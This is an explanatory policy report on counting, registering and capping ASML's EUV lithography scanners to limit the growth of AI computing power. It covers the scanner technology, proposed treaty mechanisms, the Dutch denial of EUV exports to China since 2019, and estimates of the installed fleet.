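# Registering and monitoring EUV lithography scanners to cap leading-edge chip capacity

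## What EUV scanners do and why an agreement might count them

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanner prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes and sells these scanners, and it reportedly counted 314 in operation in June 2026. Chipmakers use them for the finest layers of the most advanced processors and memory chips, including the AI accelerators that companies install by the thousand to train and run AI models.

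Because there are so few EUV scanners, states that wanted to slow the growth of computing power for AI could borrow an idea from arms control. They could agree to list every scanner in a common register, monitor the machines at work and limit how many more ASML may deliver. No such agreement exists, and the restriction now in force only bars EUV scanners from going to China. The literature on international control of AI chips is small, and most papers in it cover lithography machines in a sentence or a paragraph.

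### Printing one layer of a chip

A fab (a chip factory) makes chips on wafers, polished silicon discs 300 millimetres across that each carry dozens or hundreds of copies of the same design. It builds the circuits up in layers, repeating much the same cycle for each one. A coating machine spreads a film of resist, a light-sensitive chemical, over the wafer. The scanner then shines light on a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern at several times its final size, and projects a shrunken image of it onto the resist, one patch at a time, until it has exposed the whole wafer. The light changes how easily the resist dissolves, so a liquid developer washes away some parts and leaves the others. An etching machine cuts into the material wherever no resist protects it. The fab then strips off the remaining resist, adds the next material and begins again. An advanced chip needs dozens of patterned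 layers and spends about three months in the fab.

How fine a pattern the scanner can print follows from a short formula:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the narrowest line in a dense row of lines and equal gaps. The wavelength of the light is λ. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light converges on the wafer. It equals the sine of the cone's half-angle multiplied by the refractive index of the medium between the optics and the wafer. The factor k₁ covers all other influences on CD, from resist quality to the angle at which light strikes the mask. For a single exposure of dense lines, k₁ cannot fall below 0.25, and about 0.3 is realistic in volume production.

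Two generations of EUV scanner exist, Low-NA with an aperture of 0.33 and High-NA with 0.55. Their older relative, the immersion DUV scanner, prints with deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres through a film of water and reaches an aperture of 1.35. With k₁ at 0.3 in every case:

- Low-NA EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 12.3 nanometres
- High-NA EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.55 ≈ 7.4 nanometres
- Immersion DUV: 0.3 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 42.9 nanometres

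The immersion machine has by far the largest aperture, because water bends light more strongly than air or vacuum does. Its aperture is four times that of a Low-NA scanner, but its wavelength is fourteen times as long, so its lines come out three and a half times as wide. Even at the minimum k₁ of 0.25, it could print nothing narrower than about 36 nanometres in one exposure. (ASML gives 13 nanometres for Low-NA, 8 for High-NA and 38 for immersion, which imply slightly different values of k₁.) A fab can print finer lines by building one layer from several coarser steps, called multipatterning, but this takes longer and causes more defects.

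The depth over which the image stays sharp shrinks with the square of the aperture, so a High-NA scanner has about a third of the focal depth of a Low-NA one and needs flatter wafers and thinner resist.

The names companies give their processes don't match any of these widths. A "3-nanometre" chip has no feature 3 nanometres wide; the name of a process generation, or node, has long been a label. Only the transistors, the contacts to them and the lowest levels of wiring are packed tightly enough to need EUV. The upper wiring, which carries power and signals over longer distances, is many times coarser, so fabs print it on DUV scanners, which are cheaper to buy and run. Industry estimates put the number of EUV layers at about a dozen for the 5-nanometre generation of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, and at twenty or more for some versions of its next generation.

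The mix of EUV and other steps in chipmaking matters to any cap. An EUV scanner cannot make a chip without many other machines, and engineers have some choice over how many EUV exposures a wafer needs.

### Inside the scanner

EUV scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Almost everything absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors where older machines use lenses. No lamp produces useful amounts of it, so the machine makes it from tin. A generator shoots out about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 0.03 millimetres wide. A carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet twice, first with a weak pulse that flattens it and then with a strong one that turns it into plasma hot enough to radiate at the right wavelength. A curved mirror collects the light and reflects it towards the scanner's other mirrors.

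The mirrors consist of many alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and the best of them reflect about 70 per cent of the light. Eleven reflections in a row would leave about 2 per cent (0.7¹¹). Because light is so scarce inside the machine, throughput, the number of wafers exposed per hour, depends on the dose of light that each exposure needs. The mask and the wafer ride on stages that move in opposite directions while a narrow slit of light sweeps across both, which is why the machine is called a scanner.

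A Low-NA scanner is about the size of a bus, weighs around 180 tonnes and ships in about forty freight containers. ASML does not publish list prices, but press and company accounts suggest that a recent Low-NA machine costs 200 million dollars or more and a High-NA one nearly 400 million. ASML's engineers assemble each scanner in the customer's fab and continue to service it there. Scanners are much harder to smuggle than AI chips, which fit in hand luggage, because a scanner also needs a reinforced floor, a clean room and months of installation.

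ASML in turn depends on a few suppliers that nobody has replaced. Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany polishes the mirrors, Trumpf, also in Germany, builds the laser, and Cymer, a Californian firm that ASML bought in 2013, developed the light source. ASML also has few customers. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron take nearly all the machines, and a few go to newcomers and research centres. Chip production is also concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of proposals for enforcing AI agreements, notes that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI accelerator.

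### Why count scanners

The case for a cap is that limiting EUV scanners should, after some delay, limit the computing power available to AI developers. Developers improve their systems in large part by using more computing power, which comes from advanced chips, and fabs cannot make those chips in quantity without EUV scanners. The scanners are few, come from one maker and stand in known buildings.

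Counting scanners appeals largely because there are far fewer of them than chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research institute, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, or more than 60,000 for each of the 314 scanners. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of those chips to the company that owns them. Some of the rest belong to China or to smaller known firms, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Manufacturing equipment also lasts longer than chips, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. An AI chip typically works for only a few years, while the equipment can keep producing chips for many.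 They worry that a state could join an agreement, build up a chip industry under its protection and then withdraw, so they would control the equipment more tightly than the chips.

Another argument rests on the forecast growth of AI computing power. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cited forecasts that the stock would rise tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If the second forecast were right, 99 per cent of the 2030 stock did not yet exist when the paper was written in July 2025, so a limit on production could still affect it, though that share shrinks each year.

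The weakest point lies at the start of the chain, because hardware is only one input to AI and better algorithms are another. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year, which compounds to a factor of 243 over five years. Developers could therefore keep doing more with a fixed stock of chips. A scanner cap on its own would slow only the hardware input, so the MIRI draft combines its limits on hardware with a ban on some AI research. A cap also can't single out AI chips, because the same machine prints processors for phones and for AI, and the fabs could respond by giving AI a larger share of its time.

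Each link can fail separately, and the later sections take them up as follows.

| Link in the argument | How it could fail | Where the test comes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer leading-edge chips mean less computing power for AI | Fabs move scanner time from phones and computers to AI chips | What a cap would do to phones, computers and memory |
| Leading-edge chips need EUV | Fabs print the fine layers with older scanners and more steps | Whether the cap must also cover immersion DUV scanners |
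| Every EUV scanner is known and stays known | Owners misreport machines, or a state builds its own | Counting the world's EUV scanners; Declaring each machine from delivery to scrapping; Checking location and operation through telemetry and servicing; Finding EUV machines built outside the register |
| The number of scanners limits the number of chips | Machines get faster, or wafers need fewer exposures | Estimating a scanner's output from parts and materials; Converting scanners into chip output and choosing what to cap; How output can grow without new scanners |
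| States can agree on who may have new machines | Those whom the limit holds back refuse it | The limit already in force: no EUV scanners for China since 2019; Sharing out a limited number of new scanners |

### What researchers have proposed so far

The idea of declaring chipmaking machines to an international body goes back at least to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). An appendix sketches a hypothetical agreement under which each state tells an international organisation which advanced AI chips it has, where they are, their technical data and how to tell them apart, and keeps the same record up to date for "the machines that make them". A fab might cheat by declaring its machines honestly but understating their output. Baker proposes to check for this with instruments on the production line or its power supply, checks on material purchases,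 and permanent monitoring of everything that leaves the site. A fab might also hide extra machines in a secret room, which inspectors could look for by comparing the building with its declared layout, while others watched toolmakers' sales. An owner might claim to have scrapped a machine but keep it, so inspectors would attend the destruction.

Baker presents all this as a demonstration of feasibility, not a policy suggestion. His subject is chips, and he discusses the machines as a way to check how many chips there are. His account of nuclear safeguards also suggests that any register could miss undeclared sites. Inspectors who concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency eventually investigated such sites in four countries, and in three of them it acted mainly on tips from national intelligence services.

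*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to proposing a scanner register. It proposes that an international body keep a list of regulated components. EUV scanners, including High-NA models, come first on the list, in the top tier with Zeiss optics and Cymer lasers. EUV masks and resists are in the tier below. Suppliers and fabs would have to declare what they hold, each transfer would be logged in tamper-resistant records, and inspectors would check barcodes or radio tags against the paperwork. But the same scheme also covers design software and process gases, so it gives little detail on what a register should record about a 180-tonne scanner, such as its configuration, its throughput and whether it is running. The proposed quotas limit finished high-performance chips, not the number of scanners, and are modelled on American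 quotas for controlled drugs and OPEC's coordination of oil output.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes two things an inspector could learn from a site's lithography machines. The presence of EUV machines shows what kind of chip the site can make, and the number of lithography machines, like the floor area, puts an upper limit on how many it can make. The first inference is sound, though the absence of EUV machines proves less than their presence, because a site could use multipatterning instead. The second is correct but loose, since the limit covers all chips and may be far above the number of AI chips the site makes. The paper gives no figures for this limit.

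Published opinions on whether states could track EUV scanners are optimistic but brief. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that fewer than twenty facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. They think tracking critical equipment such as EUV scanners would probably make it possible to prevent covert production for years, unless another way to make chips emerges. Barnett and colleagues count "dozens" of advanced fabs, evidently using a wider definition. They list restricted access to EUV machines as one measure among many and rate such controls on equipment and materials at medium readiness, meaning they would take significant effort to implement. They also assess a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide stop to making new AI chips. Its attraction is that rivals need only check that production is zero. A cap is harder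 to verify because the machines keep running and somebody has to distinguish permitted output from excess.

The MIRI draft treaty is the only one of these texts with provisions in legal form. Article II counts lithography tools as "AI chip manufacturing equipment", along with machines for etching, deposition, measurement, testing and packaging. Article V sets up a register of chips rather than scanners. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party lists every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen Nvidia H100 accelerators, giving location, type, quantity and serial numbers. It then updates the list at least every 90 days. Article VI puts chip factories and "key inputs" under monitoring, and the commentary names EUV machines as one such input.

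Article VI also bars parties from selling or transferring chipmaking equipment unless the treaty's technical body authorises and tracks the transfer. Chip transfers between parties have a presumption of approval, but each equipment transfer needs the consensus of an Executive Council, which must weigh the risk that the recipient will divert the machine or leave the agreement. Transfers to buyers outside the agreement have a presumption of denial. A later paragraph allows the Council to limit yearly production of AI chips so that parties can replace old chips and expand modestly but not stockpile.

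The articles on chips and chipmaking neither create a register of scanners nor cap deliveries, but they could come close to doing both. A body that authorises and tracks every transfer would record new machines from the first day, though not those already installed, and the Council could stop deliveries by withholding its consent. The Council's founding members are the United States and China. The Netherlands, where ASML assembles the machines, has no seat at the start, and neither does Taiwan, whose largest company, TSMC, is a principal buyer. Scher and colleagues hope that Taiwan would declare itself bound, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Without that or a similar arrangement, the presumption of denial would apply to TSMC.

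Koopmanschap and Barten compare the measures in eight proposals, including the MIRI draft and the scheme of Al Ramiah and colleagues. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production, but only two include export controls on fab equipment, and the same two include caps on chip production. The comparison has no row for a register of scanners or a limit on their delivery. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because such plants are too large and complex. They expect the need to track equipment as well as chips to grow as dangerous systems require less computing power, but they don't specify what such tracking would record or who would do it.

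## The limit already in force: no EUV scanners for China since 2019

China is already, in effect, under a cap of zero EUV scanners. ASML has had no Dutch licence to ship one there since mid-2019. This limit exists because one licence expired and Dutch ministers have not granted another. It is not written into any treaty.

### How the licence lapsed

EUV lithography is on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states agree which dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to control. China is not a member, so ASML needed a licence from the Dutch government to sell a scanner there.

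The buyer was reportedly Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. According to Nikkei Asian Review's *ASML chip tool delivery to China delayed amid US ire* (2019), SMIC placed its order in April 2018, shortly after Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, from American technology. The scanner and its service contracts cost about 150 million euros, more than SMIC earned in all of 2018. ASML was to deliver the scanner at the end of 2019 and finish installing it by mid-2020. ASML has never named the customer, but SMIC told reporters that the project was at the "paperwork stage".

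The Dutch government granted ASML a licence for the sale in 2018, and an American campaign against the sale began the same year. The fullest account of how the Dutch government changed its mind is *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020), a Reuters report that relies largely on unnamed officials. Officials from the two countries held at least four rounds of talks, some of them at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, pressed the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, during a visit to The Hague in June 2019. On 18 July, when Rutte visited the White House, American officials gave him a classified report on what might follow if China acquired the technology.

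According to a public database of the Dutch foreign ministry, the licence had already expired unused on 30 June 2019, eighteen days before the White House meeting and about six months before the planned delivery. The Dutch government could block the export without revoking the licence, by leaving its renewal undecided. The eight weeks that Dutch rules allow for such a decision passed without a new licence.

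Accounts of the cause of the delay differed at the time. One of Nikkei's sources thought ASML was voluntarily holding the scanner back to avoid angering Washington. *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports delayed China order is due to US pressure* (South China Morning Post, 2019) reports that ASML denied this and said it was waiting for a licence. The denial is convincing, since ASML could not lawfully have shipped the scanner after June, but it doesn't explain why the licence never came. The American ambassador soon gave much of the explanation, stating on the record in *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (DutchNews.nl, 2020) that Washington had made its objections "very clear to the Dutch". China's ambassador had warned the same week that giving way would damage relations between China and the Netherlands.

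In 2020 the Dutch defence ministry advised the foreign ministry to allow no EUV exports to China. According to the Taipei Times (2023), it gave two reasons. Exports would make a NATO country more likely to face weapons that an adversary had produced independently, and the United States had made an urgent appeal. A newspaper obtained the advice nearly three years later under the freedom of information law. Parliament had learned much less in public. Trade minister Kaag's October 2020 reply to a committee's question put the status of ASML's licence application, filed sixteen months earlier, in a confidential annex (*Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking (XVII)*, 2020).

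The policy outlasted the US administration that had pushed for it. Less than a month after Joe Biden took office in 2021, his national security adviser raised cooperation on advanced technology with the Dutch, according to Chinascope (2021), a digest of Chinese-language news. Earlier, the sale of an EUV scanner to China had been legal for about a year, and only the long delivery time kept the machine in Europe until governments changed their minds. Press reports now often claim that the Netherlands has never permitted an EUV export to China, which is slightly wrong and leaves out a fact useful to anyone designing a cap.

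### Who can stop a scanner

Wassenaar's members decide by consensus what goes on the control list, but each runs its own licensing, so Wassenaar itself cannot block an export. The consensus rule makes the list hard to extend because Russia is a member. In a March 2023 letter to parliament, *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), the Dutch trade minister rated the chance of agreement on new chipmaking controls as small for this reason. The same rule prevents any single member from having the EUV entry removed.

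The European Union turns the Wassenaar list into binding law as Annex I of its Dual-Use Regulation. The entry for scanners, as restated in the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022), covers any machine whose light source has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. It therefore covers every EUV scanner, whatever its aperture or age, because they all use light of 13.5 nanometres. The entry also covers machines with longer wavelengths if they can print features of 45 nanometres or less, calculated with the line-width formula given earlier and a fixed factor of 0.35. For an immersion DUV scanner that gives 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or 50 nanometres, just outside the limit. To control the best immersion machines in 2023, the Netherlands used a factor of 0.25 in its own version of the formula, which lowered the result to about 36 nanometres. Wavelength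 is a much safer test for a register than calculated performance, which would invite the same arguments over constants.

The EU can change the list but does not grant the licences. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), in force at the time of the SMIC order, left export decisions to national authorities, and its 2021 successor does the same. Because ASML assembles its scanners in Veldhoven, the Dutch trade minister decides whether to license their export.

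The regulation also lets a member state control goods outside the EU list on grounds of public security or human rights. The Dutch government used this power in its *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). For EUV, it mainly added pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off the mask, and the equipment for making them. An exporter must state the final destination and the end user, and customs may ask for the sales contract and a declaration of use. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and can withdraw it if the exporter gave false information, if somebody breaks the conditions or if foreign and security policy requires it. Officials expected only about twenty applications a year. Part of this national list moved into the EU list with effect from 15 November 2025, under the Dutch government's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken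 van 20 november 2025* (2025).

None of these rules singles out China. They require a licence for exports outside the EU, and the government weighs each case. The March 2023 letter gives three aims: to prevent undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid unwanted long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The third aim is partly commercial, unlike the aim of a cap meant to slow AI. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, described the system more simply in *optics.org*'s report *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020), saying that the company could sell to any Wassenaar member but needed a licence for China. But Taiwan is not a member either, and TSMC is one of ASML's largest EUV customers, so the difference between Taiwan and China comes from Dutch policy.

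The United States had no direct way to block the sale in 2019. Its rules allowed it to demand a licence for many foreign-made goods bound for China if American components made up more than 25 per cent of their value. Alper and colleagues report that the Commerce Department audited ASML's scanner and found that it fell short of this threshold. One of Nikkei's sources said that ASML made a fifth of the components for its machines at a plant in Connecticut. If those components made up a similar share of the scanner's value, a modest cut in the threshold might have covered it. By November 2019 the department was considering a cut for some cases.

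American law has since reached further. The foreign direct product rule applies to goods made abroad with American technology, even if few of their parts are American. A 2023 rule on chipmaking equipment from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) also covers certain activities of "U.S. persons", which matters to a company with American staff. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) acknowledged that U.S. rules published in October 2023 restricted some of its immersion scanners, although it builds them in the Netherlands. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict the older machines further. In practice, either the Dutch or the American government can now block a sale to China, even if the other allows it.

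### Whether the denial worked

The limit has held on the narrowest test, since nobody has publicly shown that a complete ASML EUV scanner ever reached China. ASML said in June 2026 that it had never shipped one there, nor any part specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China after report of US concern*). It was responding to a suspicion raised by the American commerce secretary, whose department has not published its evidence. ASML has an interest in denying the suspicion, but it would also have a great deal to lose if its statement proved false.

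The denial's effect on China's efforts to build its own scanner is harder to judge. Supporters argue that it preserved a gap that China could not close quickly. Woo and Yang (2021) report in *China Wants a Chip Machine From the Dutch. The U.S. Said No* that the American lobbying was prompted by an estimate that China was at least ten years behind ASML. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reached a similar figure, and Slashdot's *The Tech Cold War's 'Most Complicated Machine' That's Out of China's Reach* (2021) quotes one of its analysts on the subject. Ten years from 2021 is 2031, so events have not yet confirmed or refuted the forecast.

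The limit appears to be holding so far. A Reuters report carried by Euronext (2026) says that China can still neither make nor obtain EUV machines. It adds that China plans to build five immersion DUV scanners in 2026 and twenty in 2027, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025. Since the 2027 target is only about 15 per cent of ASML's volume in this older technology, China is probably some way from producing EUV scanners in quantity.

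Critics think the denial made China try harder. Wennink warned in 2021 that export restrictions could backfire. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reports that Dutch officials now make a similar case against the MATCH Act, which they fear would speed up China's own chip industry. Both have an interest in the argument, because ASML earns a large part of its revenue in China. A prototype EUV machine is better evidence. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had built it in China. Chinese firms have also made advanced chips without EUV, by multipatterning.

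The order of events does not prove that the denial caused any of this. China had made chipmaking a national priority and was already spending tens of billions of dollars on it by the time the sale collapsed, and the action against ZTE had given Chinese companies a reason to distrust foreign suppliers before SMIC placed its order. But SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, still preferred to buy from ASML in 2018, and while it could do so, a Chinese EUV company would have struggled to find customers for an inferior machine. The denial removed that competition from the Chinese market. This probably sped up the Chinese programme, though nobody can measure by how many years.

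Both readings can be true. The denial has kept EUV scanners out of Chinese fabs for almost seven years past the planned delivery date, but it has probably also strengthened China's effort to build its own, which may one day close the gap. A government concerned only with staying ahead might accept that trade-off. It is worse for anyone who wants a worldwide register, because such a register depends on a single maker whose deliveries everybody can count. A second maker in China, outside the agreement, would remove much of the register's value even if its machines were slow and unreliable.

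### What a worldwide cap would need

The denial did not reduce the number of scanners in the world. Wennink told reporters in January 2020 that it would have "zero impact" on ASML's finances, since the company would ship the machines to other countries. Another customer got the machine SMIC would have received. ASML had sold 16 EUV systems in 2018 and 26 in 2019, and it planned to ship 35 in 2020. The Dutch rules neither cap the total number of scanners nor limit sales to a list of approved countries, so leading-edge capacity could keep growing everywhere outside China.

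China never consented to this limit, and the states that pressed for it accepted none on their own fabs. The lack of reciprocity matters in practice as well as in principle, because a state that has agreed to a limit and can see its rivals keeping to theirs has something to lose by cheating. China gains nothing from the present arrangement, so it loses nothing by working around it. Even the Dutch have objected to being pushed. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma argued in Washington in June 2026 that export controls should come about "on a voluntary basis", as The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* reported. His government also prefers to judge exports case by case, and a fixed cap would remove much of that discretion.

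No international body inspects the fabs or keeps its own count of the scanners, either. The Dutch government can demand declarations about the end user and set conditions to make sure that a machine arrives where the exporter said it would. When the Americans voiced their suspicion in 2026, the public could check it only against ASML's own figures. The Next Web's *The US says one of ASML's top chip tools is in China* observed that the company had to prove a negative. An agreed register with inspectors could at least establish where every known scanner was, giving China a neutral record to cite.

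Dutch export law could enforce part of a wider cap, because the minister already decides on individual machines and can attach conditions. But it would not cover every buyer. Under the EU regulation, moving goods between member states does not count as an export, so ASML needs no export licence to send a scanner from Veldhoven to Intel's fab in Ireland. For a few close partners, including the United States and Japan, a standing EU authorisation covers most listed goods without a separate decision on each shipment. A worldwide limit would have to cover both groups, so the Netherlands and the EU would need new rules for them before they could offer China equal treatment.

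## Counting the world's EUV scanners

Before states could cap EUV scanners, they would have to agree on how many there are. ASML has the best figure. In spring 2026, after American officials said they suspected there was a scanner in China, the company circulated a document in Washington defending itself. *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, gives ASML's count as 314 EUV scanners in operation and 26 decommissioned, 340 in total, with none in China.

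All three numbers are company statements. Bloomberg's reporters saw the document, but no independent body has checked the count behind it. The date of the count is not public, though it probably falls between the end of March and June. It is also unclear whether "in operation" includes scanners that engineers are still assembling, and whether decommissioned scanners were scrapped, stored or used for spare parts.

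ASML also publishes how many EUV scanners it sells, so anyone can compare the two.

### Adding up the sales

*EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a set of ASML conference slides, gives shipments up to March 2023, starting with the NXE:3400B, the first model that ASML sold in quantity. (Low-NA models carry the prefix NXE and High-NA models EXE.) The later sales figures come from ASML's accounts, which count a machine when the company books the revenue. These accounts include *Financial performance* for 2024 and 2025 and the *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026) for the latest half-year.

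| Period | EUV scanners | Of which High-NA | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models before the NXE:3400B | 15 to 25 | 0 | Estimate |
| NXE:3400B, to end of 2018 | 27 | 0 | Shipments, by subtraction |
| 2019 | 26 | 0 | Shipments, company statement |
| 2020 | 32 | 0 | Shipments, company statement |
| 2021 | 42 | 0 | Shipments, company statement |
| 2022 | 54 | 0 | Shipments, company statement |
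| 2023 | 53 | 0 | Revenue, company statement |
| 2024 | 44 | 2 | Revenue, company statement |
| 2025 | 48 | 4 | Revenue, company statement |
| January to June 2026 | 32 | 3 | Revenue, company statement |

The first row is the least certain. ASML (2014) described an order for 11 NXE:3300B scanners. Three had shipped in 2013, five had shipped or were due to ship in 2014, and ASML planned to upgrade the last three to the next model, the NXE:3350B. It booked one of the 11 as research and development, so that machine never appeared as a sale. A few pre-production scanners came before this order and more NXE:3350Bs came after it, so 15 to 25 is a fair guess for the whole group.

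The other rows add up to 358, but some machines appear in them twice. In 2022 ASML shipped 54 EUV scanners but booked revenue on only 40, because it had begun shipping machines before their final factory test and booked those sales only after the customer accepted the scanner. Most of the remaining 14 must therefore be among the 53 in the 2023 row. Without them, ASML added about 39 machines in 2023, which is consistent with the nine it shipped in the first quarter. The corrected sum is 344, or between 359 and 369 with the early models.

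That is 19 to 29 more than the 340 in ASML's document. (Adding only the sales since 2024 to the 190 machines shipped by March 2023 gives exactly 314. This is a coincidence, because the sum skips nine months of 2023.)

Part of the gap may be due to timing. If ASML counted its machines at the end of March, it missed about half of the 32 sales in the first half of 2026, and the excess shrinks to between 3 and 13.

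Installation time could account for the rest. The plan for SMIC's scanner allowed about half a year for installation. If that is still typical, around 30 scanners are in crates or partly assembled at any time, and ASML may not have counted them as operating. They would account for the whole gap, and more if the count dates from March.

The distinction between scanners shipped and scanners booked as sales is even less clear for the largest machines. ASML shipped the first modules of its first High-NA scanner in 2023 but booked no High-NA sales until 2024. By the end of that year, it had booked two and shipped a third machine. Press reports often overlook this distinction. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*, for instance, gives 48 as the number of EUV scanners shipped in 2025, but ASML's accounts give it as the number booked.

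ASML also keeps scanners for its own use, including one in a High-NA laboratory where customers can try the technology. Machines that have never left the company do not appear in the sales figures and may or may not be among the 314. The scanner SMIC ordered is another uncertain case. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* places it still in the Netherlands, which is hard to reconcile with Wennink's 2020 statement that ASML would ship such machines to other countries. A register with serial numbers would show where the scanner is.

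The sales are compatible with ASML's total but can't confirm it, because with this many adjustable terms they would fit a total ten higher or ten lower equally well.

### Which models

ASML does not publish its installed base by model. Except for the High-NA sales, which ASML reports, the numbers in the table below are inferred from the dates when each model followed the last.

| Model | Scanners sold | Kind of figure |
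|---|---|---|
| Before the NXE:3400B | 15 to 25 | Estimate |
| NXE:3400B and 3400C | 90 to 100 | Inference from shipments to mid-2021 |
| NXE:3600D | 120 to 150 | Inference from shipments and sales, 2021 to 2024 |
| NXE:3800E | 85 to 115 | Inference from sales since 2024 |
| High-NA (EXE) | 9 booked, up to 13 delivered | Company statement; upper figure inferred |

The oldest group is about as large as the 26 machines that ASML calls decommissioned. Most of the retired scanners are probably early models, since chipmakers had little reason to keep slow development machines once they had production models. If so, almost all of the 314 are NXE:3400Bs or newer.

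The upper figure for High-NA depends on an ambiguous sentence. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware mentioned one High-NA scanner at Intel and one at SK Hynix, then eight supplied to "additional partners", which could mean eight in all or ten. ASML booked three more by June, but it may already have delivered some of those by January.

A bare count of scanners hides differences in throughput between models. Maas and colleagues list the NXE:3400B at 112 wafers an hour and the NXE:3800E at 220 or more. A scanner's performance can also change after ASML sells it. In 2025 ASML upgraded so many NXE:3800Es in its customers' fabs that a substantial part of its EUV revenue moved from new systems to servicing and upgrading installed ones. Two NXE:3800Es can therefore differ in performance, and ASML does not state in its accounts how many it upgraded.

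### Which countries and owners

No public source gives the number of EUV scanners in each country, but ASML reports its total sales by customer location. Because no EUV scanners go to China, the other locations should account for all of them. South Korea accounted for 47 per cent and Taiwan for 34 per cent of ASML's sales outside China in the first half of 2026. The next table applies these shares, and those from the first half of 2025, to the 314 scanners, so every number in its last column is inferred from regional sales.

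| Location | Share of sales outside China, first half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Implied scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 38% | 47% | 118 to 146 |
| Taiwan | 37% | 34% | 106 to 117 |
| United States | 17% | 13% | 40 to 52 |
| Japan | 4% | 3% | 9 to 13 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 3% | 3% | about 8 |
| Singapore | 2% | 1% | about 5 |

The last row, Singapore, shows how crude the method is. Maas and colleagues mapped the places where customers used EUV scanners or planned to, and Singapore was not among them. Its purchases were presumably older machines, parts and service, which every other country's total also includes. The shares also cover purchases from only two recent half-years, while the fleet took more than a decade to build up.

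The regional method probably makes a larger error by undercounting Taiwan's scanners. In 2024 TSMC said it had a little over half of the world's EUV scanners, which would be about 160 or more of the 314, nearly all of them in Taiwan. The method gives no more than 117 for the whole island, although Micron has EUV scanners there too. TSMC's claim is probably closer to the truth for the existing fleet, because it bought EUV scanners in large numbers from 2019 on, whereas the Korean memory makers have only recently increased their purchases. South Korea therefore likely has fewer than the table implies. The counts for both places are uncertain by several dozen machines.

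None of the other owners has published a full count, and the public evidence mostly shows only where their scanners are. The ASML map shows Samsung at several sites in South Korea and one in Texas, SK Hynix in South Korea, Intel in Oregon, Arizona and Ireland, and Micron in Taiwan and Idaho. It also shows two research centres, imec in Belgium and IBM's site in Albany, New York. If TSMC has about 160 scanners, the other owners have roughly 150 between them. Samsung probably has the most of these, because it uses EUV for both processors and memory. The research centres need only a few machines each. Rapidus, a state-funded Japanese start-up, also needs only a few at first, and it bought its first lithography machines in 2024, according to heise online's *Lithography systems* (2025). Splitting the remainder between Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron would be guesswork.

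### What outsiders can check

The strongest evidence is ASML's quarterly results, which show how many lithography machines of each type it has sold. ASML's *Presentation Investor Relations Q4 FY 2024* (2025), for example, lists 14 EUV scanners sold in the last three months of 2024. Auditors examine the annual accounts, and overstating sales would be a serious offence for a listed company. But auditors check revenue, which doesn't show whether a scanner has since moved or stopped working.

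If ASML bought back an EUV scanner and resold it, the sales table would count it twice. In the first half of 2026, ASML sold 17 used lithography machines. All its used equipment together brought in 269 million euros, not much more than the price of one new Low-NA EUV scanner, so hardly any of the 17 can have been EUV machines.

Heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that ASML has stopped disclosing its bookings, the new orders it accepts in each period. This doesn't affect a count of existing machines, but it gives outsiders less warning of new ones.

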